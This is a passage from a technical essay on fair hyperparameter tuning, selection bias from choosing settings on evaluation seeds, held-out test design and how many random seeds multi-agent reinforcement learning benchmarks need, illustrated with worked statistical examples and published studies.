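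A fair comparison therefore needs equal tuning effort, which can be counted in several ways. A full grid of the values that Hu and colleagues list would have 576 settings for QMIX and its closest relatives, but 384 for most of the algorithms that train an actor. The amount of training data can also differ. Papoudakis and colleagues gave algorithms like MAPPO ten times as many steps as QMIX and MADDPG (40 million instead of 4 million on SMAC), because MAPPO learns only from fresh experience while the other two reuse stored experience. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO and QMIX the same number. Giving MAPPO more steps makes sense if the simulator is fast, and giving both the same number makes sense if experience is hard to collect.

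The amount of tuning can affect how algorithms rank even when each one gets the same amount. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs. In their robotics and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher can therefore find a good setting for every algorithm well before knowing which algorithm is best. Plotting each algorithm's best score against the number of settings tried would show readers whether the ranking depends on when the search stopped.

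Baselines with a single sensitive hyperparameter are still common. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a version of MAPPO that adds an exploration bonus. In a task where eight agents must pass through a narrow corridor, the baseline explored well with a bonus weight of 0.1 and did worse with 0.02 or 1. Testing only a weight of 1 would have exaggerated the new method's advantage. Son and colleagues tested all three weights and argue that their method avoids this tuning. It removes the weight but adds an update rate, which worked better low on an easy task and high in the corridor.

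In a robustness benchmark, researchers also need to tune every team for the same goal. If they tune a defended team for its return under perturbations and an undefended team for its clean return, some of the defence's apparent benefit will come from the difference in tuning.

Using identical settings for every algorithm can still make a comparison unfair. Li and colleagues used mostly the same default values for MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. They based these defaults on the code libraries for MAPPO and HAPPO, then ran a pilot study to find values that worked on most of their tasks. The defaults may suit MADDPG less well, which is a reason for caution about the finding that it is less robust to observation noise.

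### One at a time, every combination, or at random

A one-at-a-time design is cheap and easy to read, but it cannot detect an interaction, where the effect of one hyperparameter depends on another. Suppose a team scores 100 with the default setting, and that changing either hyperparameter A or hyperparameter B raises the score to 110:

| | B at default | B changed |
|---|---|---|
| A at default | 100 | 110 |
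| A changed | 110 | 90 |

A one-at-a-time sweep covers every cell except the 90. Its designer would probably recommend both changes and expect a score of 120, but the team would do worse than with the default. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 for a change and 0 for the default, the scores are

$$y = 100 + 10a + 10b - 30ab$$

The last term is the interaction, and only an experiment that changes both hyperparameters can measure it.

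Interactions between hyperparameters are plausible in practice. For each batch of experience, the number of updates MAPPO makes is the number of passes through the batch multiplied by the number of pieces the batch is split into. Yu and colleagues found that too many passes and too many pieces each hurt performance on SMAC. Doubling both might hurt even if doubling either alone does not. Hu and colleagues make one of their recommendations depend on another setting, advising the Adam optimiser when many copies of the simulator run in parallel.

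A full factorial design includes a training run for every combination of hyperparameter values. In the example, changing A adds 10 points if B stays at its default and subtracts 20 if B changes, so the average effect of A is −5. The one-at-a-time estimate of +10 is also correct, but it applies only to teams that keep B at its default.

The number of training runs in a full factorial grows very quickly with the number of hyperparameters. The values in the sweep by Li and colleagues allow 207,360 settings for MAPPO alone. Half of these differ from the other half only in early stopping, which needs no extra training, but the remaining 103,680 would require 9.3 million training runs across 18 tasks and five seeds.

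A small factorial design is much more practical. Four hyperparameters with two values each give 16 settings, or 80 runs per task with five seeds. Every run helps to estimate all four effects, because each hyperparameter takes one value in 40 runs and its other value in the remaining 40. A one-at-a-time design with the same 80 runs has five settings with 16 runs each. If the random variation between runs is the same in every setting, its estimates have 2.5 times the variance of the factorial's. The factorial also measures interactions between the hyperparameters.

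With many more hyperparameters, even two values each give too many combinations to test. Omi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Andrychowicz and colleagues trained tens of thousands of agents while varying more than 50 implementation choices. Fifty two-way choices have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. Instead of testing them all, a designer can draw the value of every hyperparameter at random for each run. To estimate the average effect of change A, the designer subtracts the mean score of the runs without it from the mean score of the runs with it. Because the other values are drawn at random, both groups contain a similar mixture of them.

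For MAPPO, the one-at-a-time sweep requires training 22 configurations with five seeds each, or 110 runs per task. The effect of a change such as switching off PopArt is estimated from five runs with it on and five with it off. If the same 110 runs each used a different random configuration, about 55 would have PopArt on and 55 would have it off. Scores would also vary more, because all the other hyperparameters would be changing. The random design still gives the more precise estimate unless the standard deviation of scores across random configurations is more than about 3.3 times that across seeds.

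Random designs have two drawbacks. Estimating the interaction between two hyperparameters as precisely as the average effect of one takes about four times as many runs. The averages also include many poor settings that nobody would deploy, so a change that helps bad settings can look better than one that improves good ones. A sensible compromise is to use random settings or one-at-a-time changes to find the hyperparameters that matter, then run a small factorial design on those.

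### The 15 hyperparameters in the sweep

Li and colleagues varied ten hyperparameters for all algorithms, two for MADDPG only, and three for MAPPO and HAPPO only.

| Hyperparameter | Default | Alternatives | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per network layer | 128 | 64, 256 | Tune for each task |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9, 0.95 | Tune for each task |
| Activation function | ReLU | Leaky ReLU, SELU, sigmoid, tanh | Leaky ReLU |
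| Initial weights | Orthogonal | Xavier | Tune for each task |
| Network type | Feed-forward | Recurrent (with memory) | Tune for each task |
| Actor's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005, 0.005 | Tune for each task |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005, 0.005 | Higher than the actor's |
| Feature normalisation | On | Off | None |
| Parameter sharing | Off | On | On for similar agents, otherwise off |
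| Early stopping | Off | On | On |
| Steps of reward before the critic's estimate (MADDPG) | 20 | 5, 25 | None |
| Exploration noise (MADDPG) | 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.5, 1 | Moderate |
| Entropy coefficient (MAPPO, HAPPO) | 0.01 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.1 | High |
| Generalised advantage estimation (MAPPO, HAPPO) | On | Off | Off |
| PopArt (MAPPO, HAPPO) | On | Off | Off |

When Papoudakis and colleagues used parameter sharing, they also gave the common network each agent's identity number so that agents could still behave differently. On the traffic grid, a shared network would learn from the experience of 25 signals at once. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing improved average returns in all their environments except the matrix games, and helped most where rewards were rare. Li and colleagues found that sharing often lowered clean return, robustness and resilience. They suggest that it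 makes specialised behaviour harder to learn, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a perturbation affects the other agents.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a way to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic's one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. GAE adds up the errors from this step onwards, with less and less weight:

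$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, GAE uses only the next reward and the critic's estimate of the rewards after it. When $\lambda$ is 1, it uses all the actual rewards, because the critic's later estimates cancel out. The sweep's default is 0.95, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a temporal-difference error 20 steps ahead about 29% of the weight of an immediate one. GAE reduces noise but passes on the critic's mistakes, which Li and colleagues suspect are larger in their tasks because rewards are sparse and variable.

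This explanation implies that GAE and the critic's learning rate may interact. A faster learning rate for the critic, which they also recommend, should give better estimates, which make GAE more useful. The sweep tested GAE only with the slower rate, so switching GAE off might help less, or even hurt, when the critic learns faster.

PopArt standardises the returns that the critic predicts, using a running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the critic's last layer whenever the scale changes so that existing predictions stay the same. Yu and colleagues found that standardising the critic's targets never hurt and often helped, especially on the MPE task Spread, where returns ranged from below −200 to 0. Li and colleagues found that PopArt lowered all three scores on average, and suggest that it is unnecessary when the reward scale is stable.

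ReLU is the function $\max(0, x)$. A unit whose input is always negative is called "dead" because it outputs zero, has no gradient and stops learning. Leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of $x$ when $x$ is negative, so the unit keeps learning. Li and colleagues propose that a perturbation can suddenly switch on a dead ReLU unit whose weights training never corrected. This would explain how Leaky ReLU could improve robustness, but they do not report counting dead units or checking whether perturbations revive them.

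Li and colleagues also found that changing hyperparameters mattered more than changing algorithms on 9 of the 18 tasks. This result depends partly on which hyperparameter values were tested. Adding a learning rate 100 times higher still would probably ruin most teams' performance and make hyperparameters look even more important.

### Combining the changes

The advice in the table comes mainly from changes made one at a time. Li and colleagues also chose a best combination of changes for each task, and used a regression to examine how the parts contributed to the whole:

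$$j \approx \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Here $j$ is the gain from the combination, $h_i$ is the gain from change $i$ by itself on the same task, and $w_i$ is a weight that the regression estimates from all the tasks. If gains were additive, every weight would be 1. A weight of 0.5 would mean that a change typically contributes half as much in combination as it does by itself.

| Change | Average effect alone | Weight in combination |
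|---|---|---|
| PopArt off | Helps | +2.05 |
| Sharing on | Hurts | +0.89 |
| Critic's learning rate 0.005 | Helps | +0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Helps | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Helps | −0.57 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.1 | Helps | −0.66 |

Several weights seem to contradict the advice if they are mistaken for effects. Parameter sharing's weight of +0.89 means that where sharing was part of the best combination, about 89% of its solo gain carried over. Sharing can still hurt on most other tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the result to sharing's success among similar agents in traffic, but they describe those agents inconsistently, which makes the advice on sharing hard to apply.

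The negative weights for Leaky ReLU and GAE are more troubling. Where Leaky ReLU improved a team by 10% alone, the model subtracts 2.4 points from the predicted gain of the combination. This is a reason to doubt that the solo benefit survives, but it does not show that Leaky ReLU harms a combination, because the regression has no terms for pairs of changes. An invented example with two tasks shows how this can mislead:

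| Task | Gains alone | Gain together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10, B: 20 | 25 |
| 2 | B: 20, C: 0 | 30 |

On task 1, adding A to B raises the gain from 20 to 25. On task 2, C does nothing alone but makes B work better. The regression therefore attributes the whole gain of 30 to B and gives it a weight of 1.5. With that weight, B also accounts for 30 on task 1, which is 5 more than the actual gain, so A gets a weight of −0.5. A's weight is negative because of the interaction between B and C, even though A helps on task 1.

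The regression also has little data for its 27 weights, and there would be at most 54 combinations if it used one best combination per task and algorithm. The weight for the largest exploration noise is exactly zero, probably because none of the best combinations included that noise level. The data also exclude failed combinations, which would be especially useful for finding harmful interactions.

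The sweep already includes the default, GAE off, and a higher critic learning rate, so testing the two changes together would require only the setting that combines them. That would take 18 tasks × 5 seeds × 2 algorithms, or 180 runs, about 6% of the 3,060 trained policies. It would also be worth training one setting that follows all the general advice at once, since the best combinations differed from task to task.

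### Whether the effects carry over

Li and colleagues checked their most surprising advice on three standard environments, using MAPPO with five seeds and two tasks per environment. The last two tasks in the table divide a robot's joints among several agents, as in MaBrax.

| Task | Default | Sharing off | GAE off | PopArt off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.40 | −11.39 | −11.39 |
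| MPE Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 | −26.12 | −31.86 |
| SMAC `3m` | 18.62 | 11.58 | 18.80 | 18.75 |
| SMAC `2s3z` | 28.74 | 25.21 | 28.07 | 28.80 |
| Ant-4x2 | 12,256 | 17,261 | 8,253 | 8,716 |
| HalfCheetah-6x1 | 19,273 | 28,280 | 6,629 | 8,876 |

Without parameter sharing, the return fell by 38% on `3m` and rose by 41% on Ant-4x2. This fits the idea that similar soldiers can use the same network, while the joints of a robot need different ones. Switching GAE off reduced the return on HalfCheetah by about two thirds, so the general advice to omit it would hurt performance there. Li and colleagues conclude that these effects depend on the task, and they describe those of GAE and PopArt on MPE and SMAC as negligible or slightly negative. On Spread, however, the return was clearly worse without PopArt, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' earlier finding on the same task.

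The check also has parameter sharing on by default, while the main sweep has it off. The tests of GAE and PopArt therefore changed both the environment and the sharing, and either could explain the different results. The table appears to contain only clean returns, and a change that raises clean return on Ant-4x2 might still make the robot more fragile when a sensor fails.

Some evidence suggests that good settings carry over from one training method to another. Li and colleagues used the best settings for their ordinary teams with ERNIE, a method for training robust teams. Robustness improved by an average of 65.83% over ERNIE at the default settings. This percentage has the same unstable denominator as their other relative changes, but its direction suggests that a defence doesn't remove the need for tuning.

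Omi and colleagues provide much more data on transfer between tasks, though for a different kind of learning. Their policies learn only from fixed sets of recorded behaviour, either by imitation or by offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. The study involves no teams or perturbations. It covers ten algorithms, 114 datasets and 162,864 trained policies, and took nearly a million GPU hours.

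Across the whole search, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar. For each pair, Omi and colleagues then measured how strongly each hyperparameter's value correlated with the score. A few hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the correlation. For one algorithm with 12 hyperparameters, the top three typically accounted for 74.5% of the total, compared with 25% if all 12 had correlated equally strongly.

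The most important hyperparameters often differed between robotics and navigation tasks. For one imitation method, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions planned at once mattered more on several tasks. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. Sensitivity results therefore transferred well between similar games but poorly between more varied tasks. The four environments in the sweep by Li and colleagues are at least as varied, so a hyperparameter that hardly matters for drones could still be important for power grids.

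Omi and colleagues used rank correlation, which detects steady increases or decreases. If moderate exploration works best and both extremes are bad, the correlation can be close to zero even though the hyperparameter matters a great deal. Looking at one hyperparameter at a time also misses interactions between them. Part of their search favoured values that had already done well, so it sampled values less evenly than a purely random design would.

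Good hyperparameter values transferred between environments better than rankings of hyperparameter importance did. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of settings from other environments and used the median of each hyperparameter, or the most common value if it was categorical. On 25 held-out environments, these values raised the interquartile mean score from 0.47 with the software's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning on each environment reached 0.93, so the transferred values achieved half the gain from full tuning without any tuning on the new environment.

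Choosing each value separately could still produce a bad combination. In the earlier example with A and B, the two best settings each change one hyperparameter. If A-only settings were common among the top results for some tasks and B-only settings for others, picking values one by one could give the combination that scores 90. Omi and colleagues guarded against this by testing complete settings on environments not used to choose them. A benchmark designer could do the same before fixing the default for a one-at-a-time sweep, since every effect is measured relative to that default.

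## Selecting settings on the same evaluations that score them

When researchers try many settings and report the best score, that score is usually too high. The top setting may well be good, but it is also likely to have had lucky seeds, so part of its lead would disappear if the researchers trained it again with new seeds.

Suppose that all 34 settings in a sweep are equally good, with a true mean return of $\mu$. Each setting's measured score is an average over $m$ seeds. If the seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors are independent and normal, the best of the 34 scores is on average

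$$\mu + 2.1\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The winner therefore looks about 2.1 standard errors better than it is. With $\sigma = 10$:

| Seeds per setting | Standard error | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Halving the overstatement takes four times as many seeds. Adding settings increases it slowly: with 100 settings, the factor of 2.1 becomes 2.5.

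The problem is smaller when some settings really are better. If the settings' true mean scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10, then with five seeds the winner scores about 23 points above the average setting, of which about 19 are real and 4 are luck. Selection still finds a good setting, but that setting's score needs to be checked separately.

### Early stopping

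For early stopping, Li and colleagues evaluate a team at regular intervals during training and keep the version with the highest sum of clean return, robustness and resilience. These are also the three scores they report. On average, early stopping improved clean return by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48%.

Some of this gain is probably real, because robustness and resilience kept changing after clean return had levelled off. But the selection rule can never lower the measured sum, since the final policy is one of the candidates. Even if a team stopped changing halfway through training, its later evaluations would still differ by chance, and the rule would pick the highest. With 20 such evaluations, this alone would raise the measured sum by about 1.9 standard errors. The improvement is statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but a test against zero change cannot distinguish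 better policies from selection among chance differences.

Chance could even explain why robustness gained the most. If the errors in the three scores are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$, the expected false gain in score $i$ is

$$1.9\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2}}$$

The gain grows with the square of a score's noise. If the robustness score were a little more than twice as noisy as the other two scores, its gain would be about five times as large, close to the reported pattern. However, real fluctuations in the policies would produce the same pattern.

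Testing the saved policies on new episodes would separate the two explanations without retraining any teams. Gorsane and colleagues include this step in their recommended protocol, which re-evaluates the best policy found during training on 320 episodes, ten times the usual number. The new episodes remove the bias, and the larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

The rule also uses the test perturbations to choose the policy, an advantage that new episodes would not remove. An engineer who doesn't know how the sensors will fail cannot do this. The published rule does not specify which of the 13 perturbations count towards the sum. If only some do, the gains under the others would be a fairer test. Choosing the policy with the best clean return would be a useful comparison because it requires no knowledge of the perturbations.

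### The best settings for each task

For each task, Li and colleagues chose the combination of changes that performed best on clean return, robustness and resilience together. Compared with the default, the chosen settings improved these same scores by 52.60% for clean return, 34.78% for robustness and 60.34% for resilience.

The paper does not make clear how the researchers chose these sets, and the bias depends on the procedure. They may have combined the changes that helped individually and trained once with each combination. Each combination's score would then come from new training runs and be almost unbiased, even if luck had influenced the choice of changes. Alternatively, they may have scored many complete settings and reported the highest score, which would leave the full bias in place.

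Li and colleagues do not describe a final test on seeds, perturbations or tasks that played no part in selecting the settings. They measured robustness and resilience on the same five seeds they used for clean return. The sample commands in their appendix load a trained policy and perturb it, without separate test seeds. The full code and training logs could show which settings they compared and whether they retrained policies with the settings they selected.

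If the 23 settings available for MAPPO were equally good, a rough calculation suggests that the winner would score about 1.9 standard errors above its true performance. For luck alone to produce the 34.78% gain in robustness, the standard error would have to be 18% of the default team's margin over an untrained team. With five seeds, that means a standard deviation between seeds of 40% of the margin. The corresponding standard deviations are 61% for clean return and 70% for resilience.

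Variation that large seems unlikely on most tasks, though it could happen where the default team barely beats an untrained one. With a standard deviation of 20%, luck could add about 17 percentage points if the settings were equally good, and less if some were truly better. Luck could therefore explain a substantial part of the gains, but probably not all of them.

Selection does not inflate the average effect of a single change in the sweep, such as switching off PopArt, because that average includes all the tasks, whether or not the change helped. The average becomes biased only when someone picks out the largest effects.

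Choosing one setting for all the tasks would also reduce the bias, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. With 18 tasks and independent errors of equal size, the standard error of a setting's average is about 4.2 times smaller than on a single task. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar advantage for DQN, a single-agent algorithm, on a set of small control tasks. It simulated experiments with few seeds and measured how far the chosen setting's true performance fell short of the best available. With ten seeds or fewer, the shortfall was several times larger when each environment had its own setting than when they all shared one. This shortfall differs from the bias, which is the overstatement of the chosen setting's score, but both come from the same noise.

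### What the ERNIE test adds

Li and colleagues have good evidence that their winning settings were not merely lucky. The same settings also helped ERNIE, which trains robust teams by discouraging sharp reactions to small changes in observations. Robustness improved by 65.83%, clean return by 89.43% and resilience by 82.96%.

Lucky seeds in the original sweep cannot easily explain this, because ERNIE required new training runs. Li and colleagues do not say whether they reused the seed numbers, but the same number would produce a different run under a different training method. If the chosen settings had no real advantage, the expected improvement would be close to zero.

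However, the ERNIE test used each setting on the same task for which it had been the best choice. Li and colleagues also mention no new perturbations, so a setting that happened to suit the original 13 types would keep that advantage. In their slides, they conclude that the settings generalise to "robust MARL methods", but ERNIE is the only such method they tested.

Settings chosen partly by luck usually do worse when tested again. The ERNIE gains are larger than the original ones on all three scores, but this means little because the percentages have different denominators. The test is good evidence that the chosen settings help on these tasks, though it cannot measure how much of the original 52.60% was due to luck.

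A more direct check would be to retrain the ordinary teams with the chosen settings and new seeds. For 18 tasks, three algorithms and five seeds, this would take 270 runs, about 9% of the 3,060 trained policies.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, compared the scores of tuned settings on the seeds used for tuning and on new ones. In one experiment, they tuned PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself up. They used random search and DEHB, an evolutionary search that tries many settings in short runs and continues with the best. Lower scores are better:

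| Seeds used for tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 | 156.0 | 464.8 |

With random search, the gap was largest after tuning on a single seed and disappeared with ten. The DEHB settings did far worse on new seeds, which Eimer and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the tuning seeds.

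Lucky selection is unlikely to fully explain the DEHB result. An Acrobot episode normally ends after 500 steps, so an average of 465 means the agent nearly always failed. If a successful episode takes about 80 steps, the agent succeeded on roughly 8% of new seeds. A setting with that success rate would succeed on all five tuning seeds about four times in a million. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs probably contributed, so the random-search results are better evidence of ordinary selection bias.

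Evidence from supervised learning is more reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers. In each experiment they trained one model with 30 different settings, then chose the best setting twice, once on validation data and once on test data.

Choosing settings on the test data raised test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. The average gain was usually smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Nearly half the CIFAR-10 experiments showed no gain, almost always because both selection methods chose the same setting. Model rankings barely changed on any of the five benchmarks.

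These results apply better to early stopping than to the choice of settings. Fregonara and colleagues scored the same trained models on both sets of data, so a model with a lucky training run could score highest on both. Their experiment therefore measured noise from the choice of test examples, which is much like noise from evaluation episodes in reinforcement learning, but not what happens when researchers retrain the winning setting with a new seed.

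The rankings also held because every model received the same advantage. Comparing a selected setting with a fixed default gives that advantage only to the selected setting. Fregonara and colleagues make a similar point about comparing models tuned on test data with models tuned on validation data.

### Designing a held-out test

Supervised learning has a general method for choosing hyperparameters, cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into a part for training and a part for testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that reinforcement learning has no method that works as widely. What a benchmark needs to hold out depends on the claim its designer wants to make:

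| Claim | What must be new in the final test |
|---|---|
| This trained policy is robust | Evaluation episodes |
| This setting produces robust teams on this task | Training seeds |
| The setting also helps against unfamiliar perturbations | Training seeds and perturbations |
| The setting also helps on other tasks | Training seeds and tasks |

Using different seeds for tuning and evaluation is the easiest step, and some recent studies already do it. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method with four seeds, then ran the chosen settings with ten new seeds. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added 100,000 to its tuning seeds so that they could not overlap with its evaluation seeds.

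The designer can also use the seeds from a finished sweep more carefully. With five seeds, the designer chooses the setting that does best on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each seed has been the test seed once. The average of the five test scores is a fair estimate of how well a setting chosen with four seeds performs, and it requires no extra training.

If the setting includes early stopping, the designer should apply the stopping rule separately in each new training run and then test the saved policy on new episodes. Testing it on the episodes used to choose it would bias the score, even though the training seed was new.

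Holding out perturbations takes more thought because some of the 13 types are similar. If a setting was chosen under random noise in all agents' observations, scoring it under random noise in one agent's observations is an easy test. Holding out a whole modality is a harder one. For example, the designer could choose settings using observation perturbations on four seeds, then score them under action perturbations on the fifth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out scenarios as well as seeds, which for a communication network could mean days with heavy traffic or failed links.

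New conditions can reveal failures that new seeds would miss. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon et al., 2026) trained MAPPO and QMIX teams against several opponent strategies in SMAX. The teams won about 60% of battles under the conditions they had trained on, but about 20% under unfamiliar ones. More seeds under the original conditions would only have made the 60% estimate more precise. The experiment tested trained policies, however, rather than hyperparameters.

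*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* partly separates tuning tasks from test tasks. In one benchmark, each domain has five similar tasks of increasing difficulty. The researchers tuned on the second and fourth and used the chosen setting for all five. An average over all five includes the two tuning tasks, so a separate average over the other three would be a cleaner test. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, the designer could choose a setting on three of the environments and score it on the fourth.

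Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method equal tuning effort and the same test seeds. The designer should also fix the settings before looking at any test scores. If researchers adjust the settings after a disappointing result and rerun the test, they have used the test seeds for tuning and need new ones for testing.

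## How many seeds, and how to divide a fixed compute budget

Holding out one of the sweep's five seeds for a final test leaves four for choosing between settings, which is very few when two runs of the same setting can produce very different results.

### Why the same setting produces different teams

Agents' first random actions determine which experience they learn from, so a small initial difference between seeds can grow throughout training. Teams also vary because each agent adapts to teammates that are still learning, and the team can settle on any of several conventions.

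In one task in *ConventionPlay* (2026), agents must meet at one of six landmarks. If all six give the same reward, different seeds may produce teams that meet in different places but earn equal scores. In other versions, some landmarks give larger rewards. A team that has settled on a poor landmark may stay there, because no agent gains by going to a better one alone. The scores then form clusters, one for each reward level.

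*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents partly cooperate and partly compete, reports two clusters of returns for MADDPG on one task. The first seven seeds apparently produced returns mostly in the higher cluster, and the lower cluster emerged with ten more seeds. A statistical test supported two clusters for MADDPG and the closely related MATD3, but not for a third algorithm whose returns looked similar on a plot.

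Suppose that half of all runs score 60 and half score 100, so the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 20. Five seeds will all get the same score one time in 16, and the researcher will then be confident of a mean that is wrong by 20 points. If all 612 combinations of task and setting in the sweep behaved like this, about 38 would look perfectly consistent by chance. A rarer outcome is even easier to miss. If one run in five fails, five seeds will show no failures 33% of the time, and it takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

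*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, shows how a few seeds can agree by chance. On two of its eight tasks, the uncertainty looked smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. Plotting each seed's score as a separate point would at least show clusters that an average hides.

### What five seeds can detect

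A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For five seeds with a standard deviation of 20, it is

$$\bar x \pm 2.78 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt 5} \approx \bar x \pm 25$$

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from the same five scores. A setting that averages 70 could therefore plausibly have a true mean from 45 to 95.

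Comparing two settings is harder because both means are uncertain. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. With $\sigma = 20$ and $\delta = 10$, the formula gives 63, and allowing for the estimated standard deviation makes it 64. The table shows what smaller numbers achieve.

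| Seeds per setting | 95% interval for one mean | Chance of detecting a difference of 10 | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±25 | 11% | 40 |
| 10 | ±14 | 18% | 27 |
| 20 | ±9 | 34% | 18 |
| 64 | ±5 | 80% | 10 |

With five seeds, the measured difference between two settings typically has to be about 29 points to be statistically significant. If the true improvement is 10 points, a significant result will therefore usually overstate it by a factor of about three.

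Recognising clusters doesn't reduce the number of runs needed by much. In the example with scores of 60 and 100, a hyperparameter that raised the share of good runs from 50% to 75% would raise the mean by 10. Detecting that change by counting good runs takes about 58 runs per setting. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) counts runs that pass a return threshold, using 25 seeds per method on tasks that include MPE Spread. That is many seeds by the field's standards, but it would detect a change from 50% to 75% less than half the time.

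The required number of runs is proportional to the square of $\sigma/\delta$, the standard deviation divided by the difference to be detected, so halving the difference quadruples the runs. The result also depends on which standard deviation is used. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that about nine runs can detect an improvement of two percentage points, while *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates about 99. Both use the same formula, but the first uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, from repeated runs of the agent under test, and the second uses 5 points, from independent training seeds. Only the spread between training seeds can justify a claim about a training method, as *What Broke & Why* stresses.

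Tomilin and colleagues chose their number of seeds by measuring how the confidence interval narrowed as they added more. Its half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They concluded that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks, although they used ten for their main results. But the interval for almost any normally distributed data halves between three and five seeds and then narrows more slowly, so this slowdown does not show how many seeds are enough. The number needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect.

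### Why published advice ranges from ten runs to a thousand

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, consider comparisons of two algorithms on one task. Their opening example is a false positive from DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, differed significantly ($p = 0.031$), although both groups used the same code.

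They then compare two ways of exploring and calculate that a test with five seeds would miss a difference of the observed size 51% of the time, and a test with ten seeds 19%. These figures appear to be for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test, the same method gives about 68% and 31%, and 13 seeds are needed to bring the miss rate below 20%.

Calculating the number of seeds requires an estimate of $\sigma$, and estimates from small pilot studies are often too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky five-run pilot reduces the calculated number from 17 to 7. They therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more seeds afterwards than the calculation gives.

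Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used only two runs per method to estimate how many they would need to show that two ways of training an image model perform equally well within a chosen margin. They estimated 12 runs per method, with a 95% interval from 4 to 3,542. They suggest putting an upper confidence limit for the variance into the formula instead of the pilot's estimate. If the pilot's standard deviation is 20, an 80% upper limit raises the 64 runs calculated above to about 150 after a five-run pilot, and to about 90 after a 20-run pilot.

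Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ask how to summarise a few runs on each of many tasks. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with two tasks and four seeds:

| Task | Normalised scores |
|---|---|
| A | 20, 60, 70, 70 |
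| B | 50, 80, 90, 300 |

One run that scored 300 raises the ordinary mean to 92.5. The interquartile mean leaves out 20, 50, 90 and 300 and averages the remaining scores of 60, 70, 70 and 80, which gives 70.

The stratified bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty by drawing four scores at random from task A and four from task B, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the interquartile mean. One draw might be 60, 70, 70 and 70 from A, and 50, 50, 80 and 90 from B, which gives 67.5. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

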